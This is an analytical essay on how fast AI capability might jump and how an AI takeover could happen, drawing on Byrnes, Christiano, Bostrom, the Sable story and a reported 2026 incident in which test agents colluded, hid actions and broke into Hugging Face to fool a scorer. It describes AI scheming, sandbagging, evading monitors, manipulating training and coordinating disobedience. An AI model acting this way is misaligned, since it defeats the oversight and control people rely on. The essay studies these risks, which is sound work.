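*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* compares three inventions to show when technologies advance suddenly. Guns started out worse than crossbows and improved through many separate inventions, so progress was roughly continuous even when it became fast. Heavier-than-air flight arrived suddenly because few people were working on it and there are few intermediate steps between a glider and an aeroplane. Nuclear weapons also arrived suddenly, because a chain reaction does not happen at all until several physical conditions are met, however many people are working on it.

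AI can't be like flight, which drew little investment before it worked, because companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on AI. One missing part could therefore produce a sudden jump only if AI, like the atomic bomb, has a threshold below which the method is nearly useless.

The usual objection is that somebody would already have found such a valuable part. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies seldom appear years after they could have, but he gives examples of some that did, including wheeled suitcases, Bitcoin and a new shape of baseball bat that became famous in 2025. He also mentions causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from correlations, which confused researchers for decades until Judea Pearl and others gave it a simple framework.

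The suitcase and the bat are weak evidence because hardly anyone was looking for ways to improve them. Pearl's work is a better comparison, since many able people had worked on the problem and the solution turned out to be simple. Byrnes also thinks most of the money now spent on AI goes to the wrong method. If he is right, the amount spent is less relevant.

### A brain in a box in a basement

"Brain in a box in a basement" is Byrnes's label for the old picture of a small team that builds a superintelligence on very little hardware. He thinks that picture is roughly right, except that it doesn't require recursive self-improvement. He thinks large language models, the text-trained networks behind Claude and ChatGPT, will never become superintelligent. He expects someone to discover a different method that learns more like the human brain does, and guesses this will take 5 to 25 years.

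He thinks a system as capable and as fast as a person could run on something like one consumer graphics chip, and that developers could train it on one too. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and he expects the new method to need a thousandth of that. Ten H100 chips, each running at its peak of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, could do that in a little over three weeks. He thinks tens of thousands of groups around the world would be able to train a superintelligence once the method was known.

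Byrnes also expects very little research between the first impressive result and superintelligence, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years. In *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of an intelligence explosion, the same gap takes millions of person-years of research. Byrnes thinks the gap could last anywhere from zero to two years. His low end is zero because a single training run might pass both points within a week.

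His reason is that the two kinds of AI become useful in different ways. A language model learns by imitating human text, so it is useful early but has a natural ceiling near what people already know. An AI that learned like a brain would have to work things out for itself. Until it could use language and do real intellectual work, language models would beat it at everything, and few people would notice it. Any obstacle that might keep it from superintelligence would probably have kept it from being useful at all, so by the time it was impressive, most of the hard problems would already be solved.

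People who expect language models to take off quickly usually assume that recalcitrance in Bostrom's equation (the difficulty of further improvement) will rise, but that effort will rise even faster as AI joins the research. Byrnes instead expects recalcitrance to be low once researchers have the right method, so progress would be fast even if effort never increased. He agrees that an AI that was good at AI research might then improve itself, which would shorten the end of an already short period. But he asks, "by that point, does it even matter?", since an AI that good at research would be good at everything else too.

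He thinks a takeover is likely because the world would be unprepared for the system. Its developers would not need to sell it early to pay for chips, and engineers preparing it for customers could be improving it instead, so it might become superintelligent while they were still testing it. It would find unguarded chips, profitable business ideas and gullible people that no weaker system had yet exploited. Even if weaker versions spread through the economy first, he expects at least one later version to be enough of an advance to overwhelm everything that came before it.

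#### Objections to Byrnes

Several commenters thought a weaker version of the new method would come first, because if a method could one day train a superintelligence on a gaming chip, an inefficient early form of it should work in a data centre. One commenter expects someone to use a much bigger cluster to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before the gaming-chip version is possible. That would give the world a warning, but it would also mean AI was speeding up AI research, the stage Byrnes wanted to leave out.

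A simple core may also be slow to develop. The same commenter says that 30 pages could explain the core of a modern language model, yet getting from that core to today's systems took many years of work. Someone else imagined that the brain might use twenty separate innovations. Researchers who had found eight might have an AI that was useful but very expensive, or about as capable as an unskilled worker, and they could need years to find the rest.

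Byrnes replies that he can't think of an obstacle that would let the new AI do impressive things but keep it from superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments. If researchers got stuck on a detail, they could consult about 100,000 neuroscience papers. His opponents think the twenty innovations, or a method a thousand times less efficient than the brain, would be enough of an obstacle.

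One objector said developers would surely train the new system on human text as well, which would make it useful earlier and make the jump in capability more gradual. Byrnes thinks adding this kind of imitation learning would do harm. When Bob says something Alice doesn't understand, she asks what he means, whereas a system that learned by imitation would start saying it too.

Another commenter doubted that the brain holds a secret, citing the neuroscientist Beren Millidge's opinion that machine learning has already discovered many of the secrets of the cortex. Several quite different kinds of language model also match the standard design without clearly beating it, which suggests that most gains come from scale.

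The objection about larger clusters is the most damaging, since leading companies already have the clusters and would have strong reason to try a promising method on them. It is weaker if the discovery belongs to an obscure team that nobody takes seriously until the last moment. Byrnes's numbers are also mostly guesses, as he acknowledges. His estimate of one graphics chip rests on his own opinions about what the brain computes. If it is 10,000 times too low, the system would need a large data centre instead of a basement, and only a few companies could run it.

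By February 2026 Byrnes accepted that language models had gone further than he would have guessed. He had also stopped using the word "plateau" for them, because a system can keep improving in some ways without ever gaining certain other abilities. He still thinks they lack the ability to keep building new concepts on top of new concepts. Humanity started with almost nothing and invented mathematics, science and the modern economy. He doubts that millions of language models in a sealed box could do the same, even over thousands of years.

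The sealed box is a fair test of Byrnes's idea, but nobody can run it. Some indirect evidence against him comes from the 722 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI published in October 2026, all written by an unreleased model. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* reports that many of them include proofs that a computer can check. OpenAI warns that the others could contain errors. Byrnes can reply that extending existing mathematics is much easier than inventing it from nothing. Still, if a model can write hundreds of new proofs, it is harder to tell where the limits of imitation are.

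### Sable

The story of Sable, the fictional AI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a useful test of how capable a system would have to be when its developers first ran it.

Sable, the AI in the book's scenario, starts with advantages that current models lack. It has a humanlike long-term memory, improves when it runs on more machines at once, and reasons in strings of numbers instead of words. According to SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the company Galvanic tests Sable on hard math problems for 16 hours, using 200,000 chips. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes the book's estimate that a person would need about 14,000 years to think as many thoughts as Sable does in that time, even if each string of numbers held no more than one English word.

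Sable spends part of the night on mathematics and the rest learning and finding better ways to think. Within an hour its reasoning has changed so much that Galvanic's monitors can no longer detect dangerous thoughts. Sable works out that escaping would let it accomplish more. Galvanic will train it further on whatever thinking solved the problems, so it repeats certain thoughts while it works so that the training builds them into every later copy. It could also prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, but doesn't, to avoid attention.

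Galvanic releases Sable to corporate customers a few days later. Copies of Sable steal its weights and get hold of 2,000 chips. Sable then tries to improve itself but fails because it runs into the alignment problem that Salib describes. It settles for gaining influence, and replaces the weights of Galvanic's next public model with weights of its choosing. Copies of that model befriend lonely people, earn money as remote workers and sabotage rival AI projects.

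Sable mainly fears a competitor it can't reach, because some military laboratories keep their systems off the internet. It designs a virus that causes twelve kinds of cancer and arranges for a laboratory worker to release it by accident. Survivors need treatments that only AI can design, so the world gives every chip to Sable's copies and lets robots replace dead workers. Ten percent of humanity is dead within six months. Sable doesn't understand its own mind or begin to improve itself until three years after leaving the laboratory, and then it becomes superintelligent very quickly.

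The story takes years, but it probably counts as a fast takeover because people mistake the epidemic for an accident. They never have a long period in which they know that an AI is trying to take power.

Whether Sable manages without self-improvement depends on the definition. It can't rewrite its own mind, which rules out self-improvement in the narrow sense until the end. But during the 16 hours it finds better ways of thinking and uses them to find more, and it manipulates its training, which changes later copies. AI is therefore doing some of the work of improving AI, though this is nothing like an explosion. AI in Context's video retelling made the design more like current models, with separate copies that reason in words, and concluded that a risky scenario might not need a major breakthrough in design. However, Sable adjusts its own weights in the video, so the video relies more directly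 on self-improvement than the book does.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that the slow route is the most likely. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, a page on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, they say they chose "an especially slow and comprehensible scenario". Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the plot could have gone almost straight from the overnight test to superintelligence.

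### Collier's objection

Collier thinks the book's story about Sable depends on a sudden jump in ability. Overnight, Sable gains an ability to steer its own training that no earlier model in the book had, and it develops a way of thinking that its maker, Galvanic, didn't expect and can't read. Nothing Galvanic learned from earlier models helps. In her view, the book presents AI as crossing a threshold beyond which no human control could work, but gives too little reason to believe such a threshold exists.

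A defender of the book answered that the story has more continuity than Collier allowed. Galvanic's engineers had already built the model to reason without words, which she accepted. Earlier models had already thought about avoiding retraining, and some had tried to escape and failed. In any story where control eventually fails, some model must be the first to escape, and it may be only slightly better than the one before it.

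That reply is correct about stories in general. A burglar who gets in need not be much more skilled than those who tried the door before. But the same argument makes it harder to explain why earlier failures taught Galvanic so little. If Sable is only slightly better than its predecessors, a safeguard designed with a margin might have held, but if it is much better, the story does need the jump that Collier describes. Collier also asks why thousands of copies with different employers would stay loyal to one plan for years. The book's main explanation is that Sable shapes its own training.

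The plot therefore shows that a takeover could precede an intelligence explosion, but it assumes the large gain in ability that needs explaining. That gain comes from a new training method, an enormous amount of computation in one night, and the model's own learning, and readers can't tell from the story how much each contributes.

### Why weaker versions usually come first

Christiano argued in 2018 that such gains are unlikely to come without warning. He expects very powerful AI to arrive before incredibly powerful AI. For example, he thinks a system that could make the world economy grow by 50% a year would come before one that could make it grow by 100%, probably by years. Developers could sell the weaker system, so somebody would build it. By the time the stronger one arrived, the world would already have changed a great deal.

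*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* suggests that if engineers can do something well after a year of work, they could probably have done it slightly less well after eleven months, because most technologies consist of many smaller improvements and work tolerably without some of them. It also reports that AI Impacts reviewed progress on many historical measures and found jumps mostly where physical facts made them likely, such as when people switched to a new method of travel or communication. The essay doesn't rule out a jump in AI, because there are enough exceptions that a specific argument for one could outweigh this evidence.

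An intelligence explosion does not by itself imply a sudden break. AI that helps researchers a little comes before AI that helps them a lot, so progress can speed up gradually long before any system matches a person. A sudden break requires a threshold below which self-improvement fizzles out and above which it sustains itself. But this argument, from Christiano, covers only the period before the fastest stage, and it is compatible with a dangerous gap of a few months if the whole process is quick enough.

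The argument is much weaker against Byrnes, who denies that the less capable version of his AI would be worth selling while language models were better. It would also be weaker if a company didn't want to sell, because the economic pressure that produces intermediate systems doesn't force anyone to release them.

### Jumps in the 2026 figures

The best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests, has never jumped several years ahead in one release. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) gives GPT-5 a score of 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra 167 in September 2026, a gain of about 16 points a year against a trend of 14 or 15. The trend did become steeper once, and Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts growth after April 2024 at about 90% faster than before.

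The best score on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, by contrast, rose sharply between March and September. In July, the ARC Prize Foundation's report *Claude Opus 5* gave that model a score of 30.2%. A forecaster who had only the March result could reasonably have expected the test to stay difficult for AI systems for years.

The leap looks smoother on another scale. If the score is treated roughly as a success rate, it can be turned into odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

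| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | 1 to 199 |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 1 to 2.3 |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 1.7 to 1 |

The odds doubled about every three weeks, both from March to July and from July to September. Three results from two companies can't establish a trend, and the odds were rising very fast. But the results show how a model can go from failing nearly everything to passing most of it while the underlying progress stays steady. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% when the foundation let it use OpenAI's own tools for managing long tasks, so part of any leap may come from the software around a model.

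Christiano's argument fits the index well but the puzzles badly. This matters for takeover because an index averages over many skills, so people could watch it rise smoothly and still be surprised by when one particular ability started to work reliably. But the puzzles were public, and each company could see its own scores climb. A gain that takes six months gives some warning to anyone who tests for the right ability.

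These figures are weak evidence about Byrnes's prediction because they all come from language models, which he expects to improve steadily until something else overtakes them. This makes his view hard to refute in advance. The best evidence against it would be language models doing the open-ended work he thinks they can't. Small systems of another kind that learned quickly from very little data would support it most strongly.

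### First run and first release

The public sees a model when a company releases it, which may be months after the company first ran it. If a developer trains a new model every six weeks and releases every third one, outsiders see steps three times as large as its staff do, so gradual progress can look like a series of jumps.

In 2026, AI companies had models that the public could not use. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not reliably stay within the limits it was given in tests. OpenAI's next public release was GPT-6.2 Astra, so customers never had access to GPT-6.1. The mathematical manuscripts also came from a model that nobody outside OpenAI could use. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration depended partly on unreleased models, whereas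 Epoch AI's public index stayed close to its trend. The two measures cover different companies, but the contrast is what one would expect if the fastest progress were in unreleased models.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare a leap in AI to 6 August 1945, when the world learned that the United States had dropped an atomic bomb on Japan. The bomb shocked almost everyone, but its builders had been working towards it for years. Secrecy can make a gradual development look sudden. Whether it was gradual makes little difference to a government that has to respond, but it matters a great deal to anyone trying to prevent the surprise, because insiders can report a gradual development while there is still time.

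Danger can also begin before release. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were taking a test, and Sable does its most important work during one. A company that checks a model carefully before selling it might already have let it run for many hours on a large cluster, with access to other software, before those checks. Anthropic's rule that keeps a newly trained model off work on future models for 14 days starts at a better time, the end of training, but it covers only that kind of work. Galvanic could have followed the same rule, since it asked Sable to do only mathematics that night.

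## Many deployed systems acting together

A company that finds something alarming in an unreleased model can decide not to release it, but it would have much more trouble withdrawing a model that already runs warehouses, assesses benefit claims and dispatches ambulances. Even if AI improved slowly and publicly for decades, with people handing it more work at each step, a fast takeover could still happen if the systems doing that work stopped obeying at about the same time.

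Paul Christiano tells a story of this kind in the second half of *What failure looks like* (2019). He thought the usual picture, in which one powerful AI surprises its makers and quickly beats everyone, was probably wrong. In the first half of the essay, AI gets better at improving whatever people can measure, such as reported crime or company profits. Without any attack, people slowly lose the ability to steer society towards things they can't measure. He calls this "going out with a whimper". The second half begins in the same world but ends in a sudden breakdown, which he calls "going out with a bang".

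### From useful systems to a sudden collapse

The problem starts in training, when developers search through an enormous number of ways a system could behave and keep those that score well. A system that does its job will score well, but so will one that seeks influence, if it understands that scoring well gets it deployed. Christiano did not claim to know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. One reason to expect them often is that influence would be useful for many different goals. But training changes a system a little at a time, so training might produce roughly the right goal before the system is sophisticated enough to fake one.

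People then try to identify and remove the influence-seeking systems, but this is hard. If they give more responsibility to systems that seem trustworthy, seeming trustworthy becomes the best way to gain influence. Any check works only while the checker understands more than the system it is checking. Once AI can outthink people, the checker has to be an AI, and the same kind of training may have made it seek influence too.

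For years these systems do profitable work and give sensible advice, so people consult them more and the systems gain influence. Now and then one fails badly. An automated company takes the money and runs, or a police system starts seizing resources because someone is trying to decommission it. Most people understand there is a risk, but nobody can say how large it is, and depending less on AI would be expensive. If people are good at stopping small failures, they may never suffer a medium-sized one that frightens them into depending less on AI.

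In Christiano's scenario, society eventually depends on AI so heavily that it could not recover from a correlated automation failure, in which many systems fail at once. Influence-seeking systems then have less reason to behave as intended, since they may gain more from a collapse than from the existing order. Christiano expects the collapse to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when society is least able to recover. A few systems respond badly to the shock, creating unfamiliar conditions in which other systems fail too, and frightened people make things worse. The influence-seeking systems survive the collapse, and people can't get rid of them.

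Another version has no visible disaster. As armies, police forces and ministries become automated, their leaders control them only through a complicated system. One day a general gives an order and nothing happens, and anything he does in response has to go through the same system.

Neither ending requires the systems to become more capable in the last few weeks. Instead, the changes are in how much they manage and whether they benefit from disobeying. So the story describes a fast takeover without rapid self-improvement just before it. It assumes that AI takes a long time to spread through society, and Christiano says that a fast enough takeoff would make this unlikely and move the same problem inside a single laboratory.

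Christiano's story shows that a takeover could happen without an intelligence explosion, but he expected one to follow soon after. In the comments, he wrote that AI capable of catastrophe would probably arrive only shortly before the "singularity", and that people's last real chance to prevent disaster might be brief.

Carl Shulman complained in the same comments that the essay left readers, including a journalist at Vox, thinking that no robot armies were involved. Christiano agreed that robot armies were an important part of the second half. But he thought people would lose control before AI could defeat a united humanity in open war, because there are easier ways to lose. The scenario therefore requires less capable AI, since people would probably be divided.

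### Why the systems would fail together

The risk of a sudden collapse depends on whether the systems' failures are correlated. Suppose 1,000 AI systems run a country's essential services, and each has a 1% chance of failing on any given day. If the failures are independent, about ten systems are down on a typical day and engineers fix them. If the systems instead share a flaw that appears only under conditions that arise on one day in a hundred, the average number of failures is the same, but all 1,000 systems work for months and then stop together, and the country collapses. Before that day, the country would have a better safety record than if the failures were independent.

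Systems that choose whether to obey raise a further problem, because each would want to know what the others will do. One commenter on Christiano's essay objected that the most influential systems would have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they would police the rest. The commenter compared them to the world's leaders, who might destroy civilisation if they all launched coups at once, though that doesn't make such coups likely. Another commenter replied that something similar did happen in China's warlord era, when many military commanders seized power without any strong means of coordinating. On this view, most leaders of rich democracies refrain from coups because they would gain nothing from them.

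A small example shows how systems could act together without a plan. Suppose 100 systems run a country. Twenty of them will stop obeying once ten others have stopped, and the other 80 will stop once 25 have. If a cyberattack knocks out nine of the 80, the remaining 91 systems keep working normally. If it knocks out ten, the 20 sensitive systems stop too, bringing the total to 30, and then the remaining 70 stop. One extra failure turns a manageable attack into a total loss of control, and officials could not have predicted this from any earlier incident that stopped at nine.

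Years later, a commenter who reread the essay found the cascade too vague. The essay does not specify whether AI must control the military for the failure to be irreversible, or how well the systems must cooperate to stop people from dealing with them one at a time. I think this complaint is right, because shared flaws explain a breakdown much better than they explain a rebellion. Systems that only break down together cause something like a very bad power cut, and people can restart them. A takeover requires systems that keep working well while refusing orders, and that can defend the buildings and power supplies they run on.

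### Handing over control

Christiano's story requires people to give AI a great deal of control. MIRI's *Takeover Not Required*, an essay that gives only its author's views, argues that they will do so enthusiastically. In 2016 Google used an AI from DeepMind to cut the energy used to cool its servers by 40%. The essay argues that a gain like this soon becomes the baseline, and nobody wants to go back.

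The author imagines two investment firms with equally good trading AIs. One employs a team to understand every recommendation before acting on it, while the other follows the recommendations blindly. Once the AI reliably beats human traders, the second firm makes far more money because it can make hundreds or thousands more trades a day. Similarly, if a hospital saves 200 patients a week with AI and 100 without it, anyone who proposes removing the AI is proposing to let 100 more people die each week. So each new system quickly becomes too valuable to unplug.

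The essay uses an example from 1931 to show how hard it would be to agree on a shutdown. When Thomas Edison died, the American government considered cutting all electric power for two minutes in his honour. Critics said this would cost tens of millions of dollars and endanger lives, so President Hoover instead led a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights. Shutting down AI would take much longer and require rival countries to agree about a threat that many experts would dispute.

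This argument is persuasive about switching off *all* AI, but a government would rarely need to do that. If one company's model misbehaved, its customers could move to a rival's model or an older version, and the essay notes that AI is making it cheaper to switch. A hospital that fell back on last year's model would keep most of its gains from AI. Switching fails only if the replacements are untrustworthy too, so the correlation between systems matters again.

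In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano agrees that people have a better chance of understanding AI systems if there are few of them and people put a lot of work into each deployment. But he expects AI to take over the work of fitting AI to new jobs as well, so oversight may weaken.

By August 2026 Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research, but figures like this are weak evidence of how far the rest of society depends on AI. AI companies probably trust AI with more than a typical hospital or ministry does. The figures also measure how much work AI does, while Christiano's story depends on what would stop working without AI and how many decisions nobody else could make. A firm can have AI write most of its software and still be able to stop using it the next day. The figures also leave out armies and electricity grids, which matter more to the argument.

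### A lead over people and a lead over other AIs

In Bostrom's account, one project gets so far ahead that nobody, including the other AI projects, can resist it. In Christiano's, no system needs to be ahead of the others. Suppose 200 AI systems each control 0.4% of the world's economic and military power, and people control the remaining 20%. Any ten systems could defeat any other one, but all 200 together have four times as much power as people.

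Mennen was describing this possibility when he said that several AIs might gain a decisive advantage over humans but not over each other. In a passage that *Contra Collier on IABIED* quotes from their book, Yudkowsky and Soares say they could have written about thousands of superhuman machine intelligences around the world, all waiting for "a calculated day" when a change of strategy would succeed militarily. They think it is hard to predict whether a single AI would come to dominate.

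The book's version assumes superhuman systems that can calculate the right day to act, and the passage does not explain how they became superhuman. Christiano's systems need less foresight because a war or a cyberattack determines when they act.

The outcome could also be mixed. Shulman imagined AI systems taking over the United States and China, including their robot armies, while Japan's AI assistants and robot army remained under human control and both kinds of state survived. He thought such outcomes were generally unstable, and that people would either use trustworthy AI to repair the damage or lose almost everything.

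If a takeover doesn't require one AI to have a lead over the others, it doesn't require self-improvement to create that lead. But 200 systems would have to end up on the same side, a problem that a single dominant system avoids because it has only one set of goals. Anyone who argues that a takeover could happen without a dominant system has to explain why the other systems would not defend people, either out of loyalty or to stop a competitor from getting stronger.

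### Whether rival AIs would check one another

Holden Karnofsky argues that if AIs collectively want something different from people and are willing to work together against them, what matters is the total number and resources of AIs compared with those of humans. Many people expect AIs belonging to different companies and governments to balance each other, as countries do, so that none could bring down civilisation. Karnofsky calls this a reasonable objection to many horror stories about AI, but thinks it fails if AIs cooperate against people.

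His reply only works if the AIs are willing to cooperate, and the objection is that they would not be. When a reader asked why they would cooperate, he said there was no clear answer. He thought that if developers had made the AIs by very similar methods, it was at least reasonably likely that they would share many goals or find it easier to cooperate with each other than with people.

Eric Drexler has argued the opposite, that collusion among diverse AI systems is fragile. People can have many systems propose plans and look for flaws in one another's work, and can reward a system that exposes a conspiracy. One honest answer is enough to reveal it, so a conspiracy has to keep every member silent. Collusion also becomes harder to sustain as the systems differ more in their training, their information and what they stand to gain. Drexler concludes that people could get useful work out of very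 capable systems without having to trust any one of them.

The usual answer is that the systems won't be diverse. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so a plot that got past one monitor might get past five. Dung and Mai make the general point that layering several safety techniques protects people only to the extent that the techniques don't fail together. Models from different companies vary more than copies do, but they learn from much of the same text through similar methods, and many businesses will buy the same few leading models.

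However, similar AIs are not necessarily allies. In Salib's paper clip example, two systems with almost identical goals can still compete for the same steel. Similar training is a strong reason to expect AIs to make the same mistakes, and so to distrust one as a check on another, but it is a weaker reason to expect them to conspire. Drexler's proposal is therefore more at risk from monitors missing a plot than from monitors joining it.

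People would also be in a much better position if some powerful AIs were trustworthy. Christiano said that his story depended on whether people had access to AI that behaved well, and that they would probably solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. A balance of power might protect people if at least one capable side supported them, but if none of the AIs cared about people, it would only determine what each AI got.

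### The July 2026 incident

The break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, is the clearest real case so far of many AI agents working together against their makers' wishes. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers 7 to 13 July, a period OpenAI chose.

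OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill. Each was meant to work alone without internet access. Some of the tasks were impossible, and agents looking for ways to cheat found they could leave messages for one another in a shared software service. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files this way, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

The agents had already worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. But they had read about the test and expected an automated scorer to check that they had found the answer in the intended way. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack did not help them.

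The agents organised themselves without an appointed leader, and many of the details of who did what changed over time. Early on, one agent handed out about a fifth of all assignments, and others delegated parts of their work. The first agent's share had fallen to about a twentieth by the time the attack began, as other coordinators emerged. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would help the group. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% soon joined in, though their reasoning showed they knew it was outside their instructions.

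This was coordination without self-improvement, at least during the attack. The agents were taking a test, so their weights stayed fixed. Working together let them reach milestones that METR thinks even long-running agents of similar ability could not have reached alone. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also reports that the agents pooled the computing power of separate runs. OpenAI suspects that they learned to communicate this way from training that allowed some agents to work as a team.

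The incident weakens the assumption that systems kept apart will stay apart, but it hardly tests Drexler's argument. Most of the activity came from one internal OpenAI model. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, also took part, and all the agents faced the same scorer. Rival companies' systems would have had less in common. Even these agents often got in one another's way, and one group ignored another's requests to pause. The agents never found a general way to cheat, and METR could not tell how much of their collaboration helped them and how much distracted them.

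They were also far from taking over anything larger. They were working toward a good test score, and the investigators saw no sign that they were trying to keep power after the test. OpenAI supplied their chips and had reduced the usual safeguards. When many of the runs ended on 12 July, activity against Hugging Face dropped sharply.

People's response is more worrying. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents using a message board, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what this meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists this among a wider set of missed warnings. Agents went on to gain full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters before a security alert on 19 July led the company to discover what had happened. The company then quarantined the model, delayed its largest training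 runs and tightened its controls, so it did act on the kind of medium-sized warning that Christiano feared people might never get.

The investigation itself depended on AI. The transcripts were too long for the three investigators to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to agents that they describe as often unreliable, using about $400,000 worth of free credits. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, to look for signs that agents had disguised their actions. It found 96 such transcripts, about 7% of the total, and missed others. There is no sign that it was covering for other agents, and METR thinks it missed them because the tampering was hard to follow. But the investigation is an early example of the immune system Christiano describes, in which people rely on AI to find out what AI has done.

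Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, was personally more alarmed. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), she wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way" from the cheating people had seen from AI six months earlier to a full takeover. She accepted that the agents were not trying hard to be secretive or to plan far ahead. But she thought that within about six months, agents would probably be able to set up a hidden group of copies inside an AI company. The group could weaken the company's monitoring and recruit newer models until it controlled the company and the development of future AI. By then, governments and armies might depend on those systems.

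A commenter on Cotra's post listed seven ways a takeover might happen, from a robot coup to biological weapons, and doubted that most would be possible within six months. Another pointed out that Cotra was predicting only the first step, the hidden group, within six months. The later steps rely on the company training better models and handing the work of building them to AI, so they involve self-improvement, at least in the inclusive sense. If the models stopped improving, the hidden group would have to wait for people to give it control of things that matter outside the company, as the systems in Christiano's story do.

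## Rapid self-improvement without a large lead

The hidden group of copies that Cotra imagines depends on the company's models getting better. Suppose they improve in a full intelligence explosion, and another company is going through its own three months behind. The leader's systems will soon be far more capable than any human, but so will the systems that might oppose them. An intelligence explosion could therefore produce superhuman AI without putting any one system in control.

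### Lead time and takeoff time

Bostrom's fifth chapter compares how long the takeoff lasts with how far the leading project is ahead of the next one. If the takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before any other has started. If it lasts decades, several projects will go through it at the same time, and none will be far enough ahead to overwhelm the rest. A takeoff of months or a few years could produce either outcome, because leads in strategically important technologies have often been about that long. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb 49 months after the United States, and the United States launched its first satellite about four months after the Soviet Union.

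In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that the leading project will probably gain a decisive strategic advantage "even if the takeoff is not fast". His reason is that a project speeds up once it passes the crossover, the point where its AI drives most of its own improvement, while a project just short of that point still depends on human researchers. The leader might also use its new abilities to stop anyone else from catching up.

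In the online discussion of *Superintelligence 7* (Grace 2014), the reading-group guide to this chapter, Katja Grace points out that the same reasoning limits the leader before the crossover. Until then, most of the leader's improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. A gap can open quickly only after the leader passes the crossover, and only if the next project takes a while to reach it.

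### What a three-month lead is worth

A lead measured in months can mean very different things in capability, depending on how capability grows. If two projects follow the same exponential curve, one behind the other, then

leader's capability ÷ rival's capability = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

If capability doubles every four months, a leader that is three months ahead is about 1.7 times as capable as its rival. If capability doubles every week, the same three months contain 13 doublings, and the leader is about 8,200 times as capable.

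In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin said that if every AI grows exponentially, the existing ratios of power stay the same. If growth is faster than exponential, he said, a small lead turns into a larger and larger ratio. He thought the worst case was a sudden leap, such as an algorithm that multiplies the value of everyone's chips by a hundred, because whoever found it first could immediately use it to find the next one.

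The most extreme smooth case is growth towards a vertical asymptote, as in Bostrom's own model, where capability would become infinite on a fixed date. In the simplest version, capability is proportional to one divided by the time left before the asymptote, so the ratio of the leader's capability to its rival's is 1 + (lead ÷ leader's time left). With a three-month lead, the leader is only 1.25 times as capable as its rival a year before it reaches the asymptote, but 4 times as capable a month before and 14 times as capable a week before.

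These last figures are much smaller than 8,200 because growth towards an asymptote happens mostly at the very end, and little of it has happened a week before. The result also depends on the strength of the feedback. In the version above, the speed of improvement rises with the square of capability. If it rises with the cube, the ratios are 2 a month before the end and 3.7 a week before. If it rises with the power of 1.5, they are 16 and 196, because weaker feedback spreads the growth over a longer period, so more of it has already happened by then.

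*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives a good reason not to take the asymptote literally. Every round of AI improving AI takes some time, which the paper calls the generation time. A continuous equation leaves this out and lets each tiny gain feed into the next instantly. With a fixed generation time, only finitely many rounds can happen before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, however large, so capability stays finite. An asymptote requires the generation time to shrink towards zero fast enough that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period. This happens if each round takes half as long as the last, but not if the rounds take a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on.

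The paper argues that generation times are highly unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops are short, such as an AI rewriting the tools around a fixed model in seconds, but they probably run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes. Others, such as designing better training runs, take months. The paper therefore predicts that growth will speed up while the generation time is falling, become a very fast exponential when it can't fall further, and finally level off.

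How far a rival falls behind depends on the phase of growth. The paper gives an example of growth that accelerates without an asymptote, in which capability grows 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If that continued, a three-month lead would give the leader a larger multiple of its rival's capability each month, though capability would remain finite. Once growth became exponential, that multiple would stop increasing.

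| How capability grows | Time | Leader's capability ÷ that of a rival three months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every four months | any | 1.7 |
| Doubles every week | any | about 8,200 |
| Monthly growth of 10%, 20%, 30% and so on | after one year | 23 |
| The same | after two years | about 850 |
| Towards an asymptote, with speed rising as the square of capability | one month before | 4 |
| The same | one week before | 14 |

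The table assumes that both projects follow the same curve, which favours the rival. If the leader also had more chips, it would have a second advantage that the rival couldn't overcome by waiting.

A lead can also be measured in model generations. Anthropic finished three unreleased models between July and October 2026, so a rival three months behind would lack the latest two or three. A three-model lead would make the leader's best model about 1.7 times as good as the rival's if each model were 20% better than the last, and a thousand times as good if each were ten times better. The paper suggests requiring the leading companies to report their generation times. Outsiders could combine these with the gain per generation to estimate how large an advantage a given lead provides.

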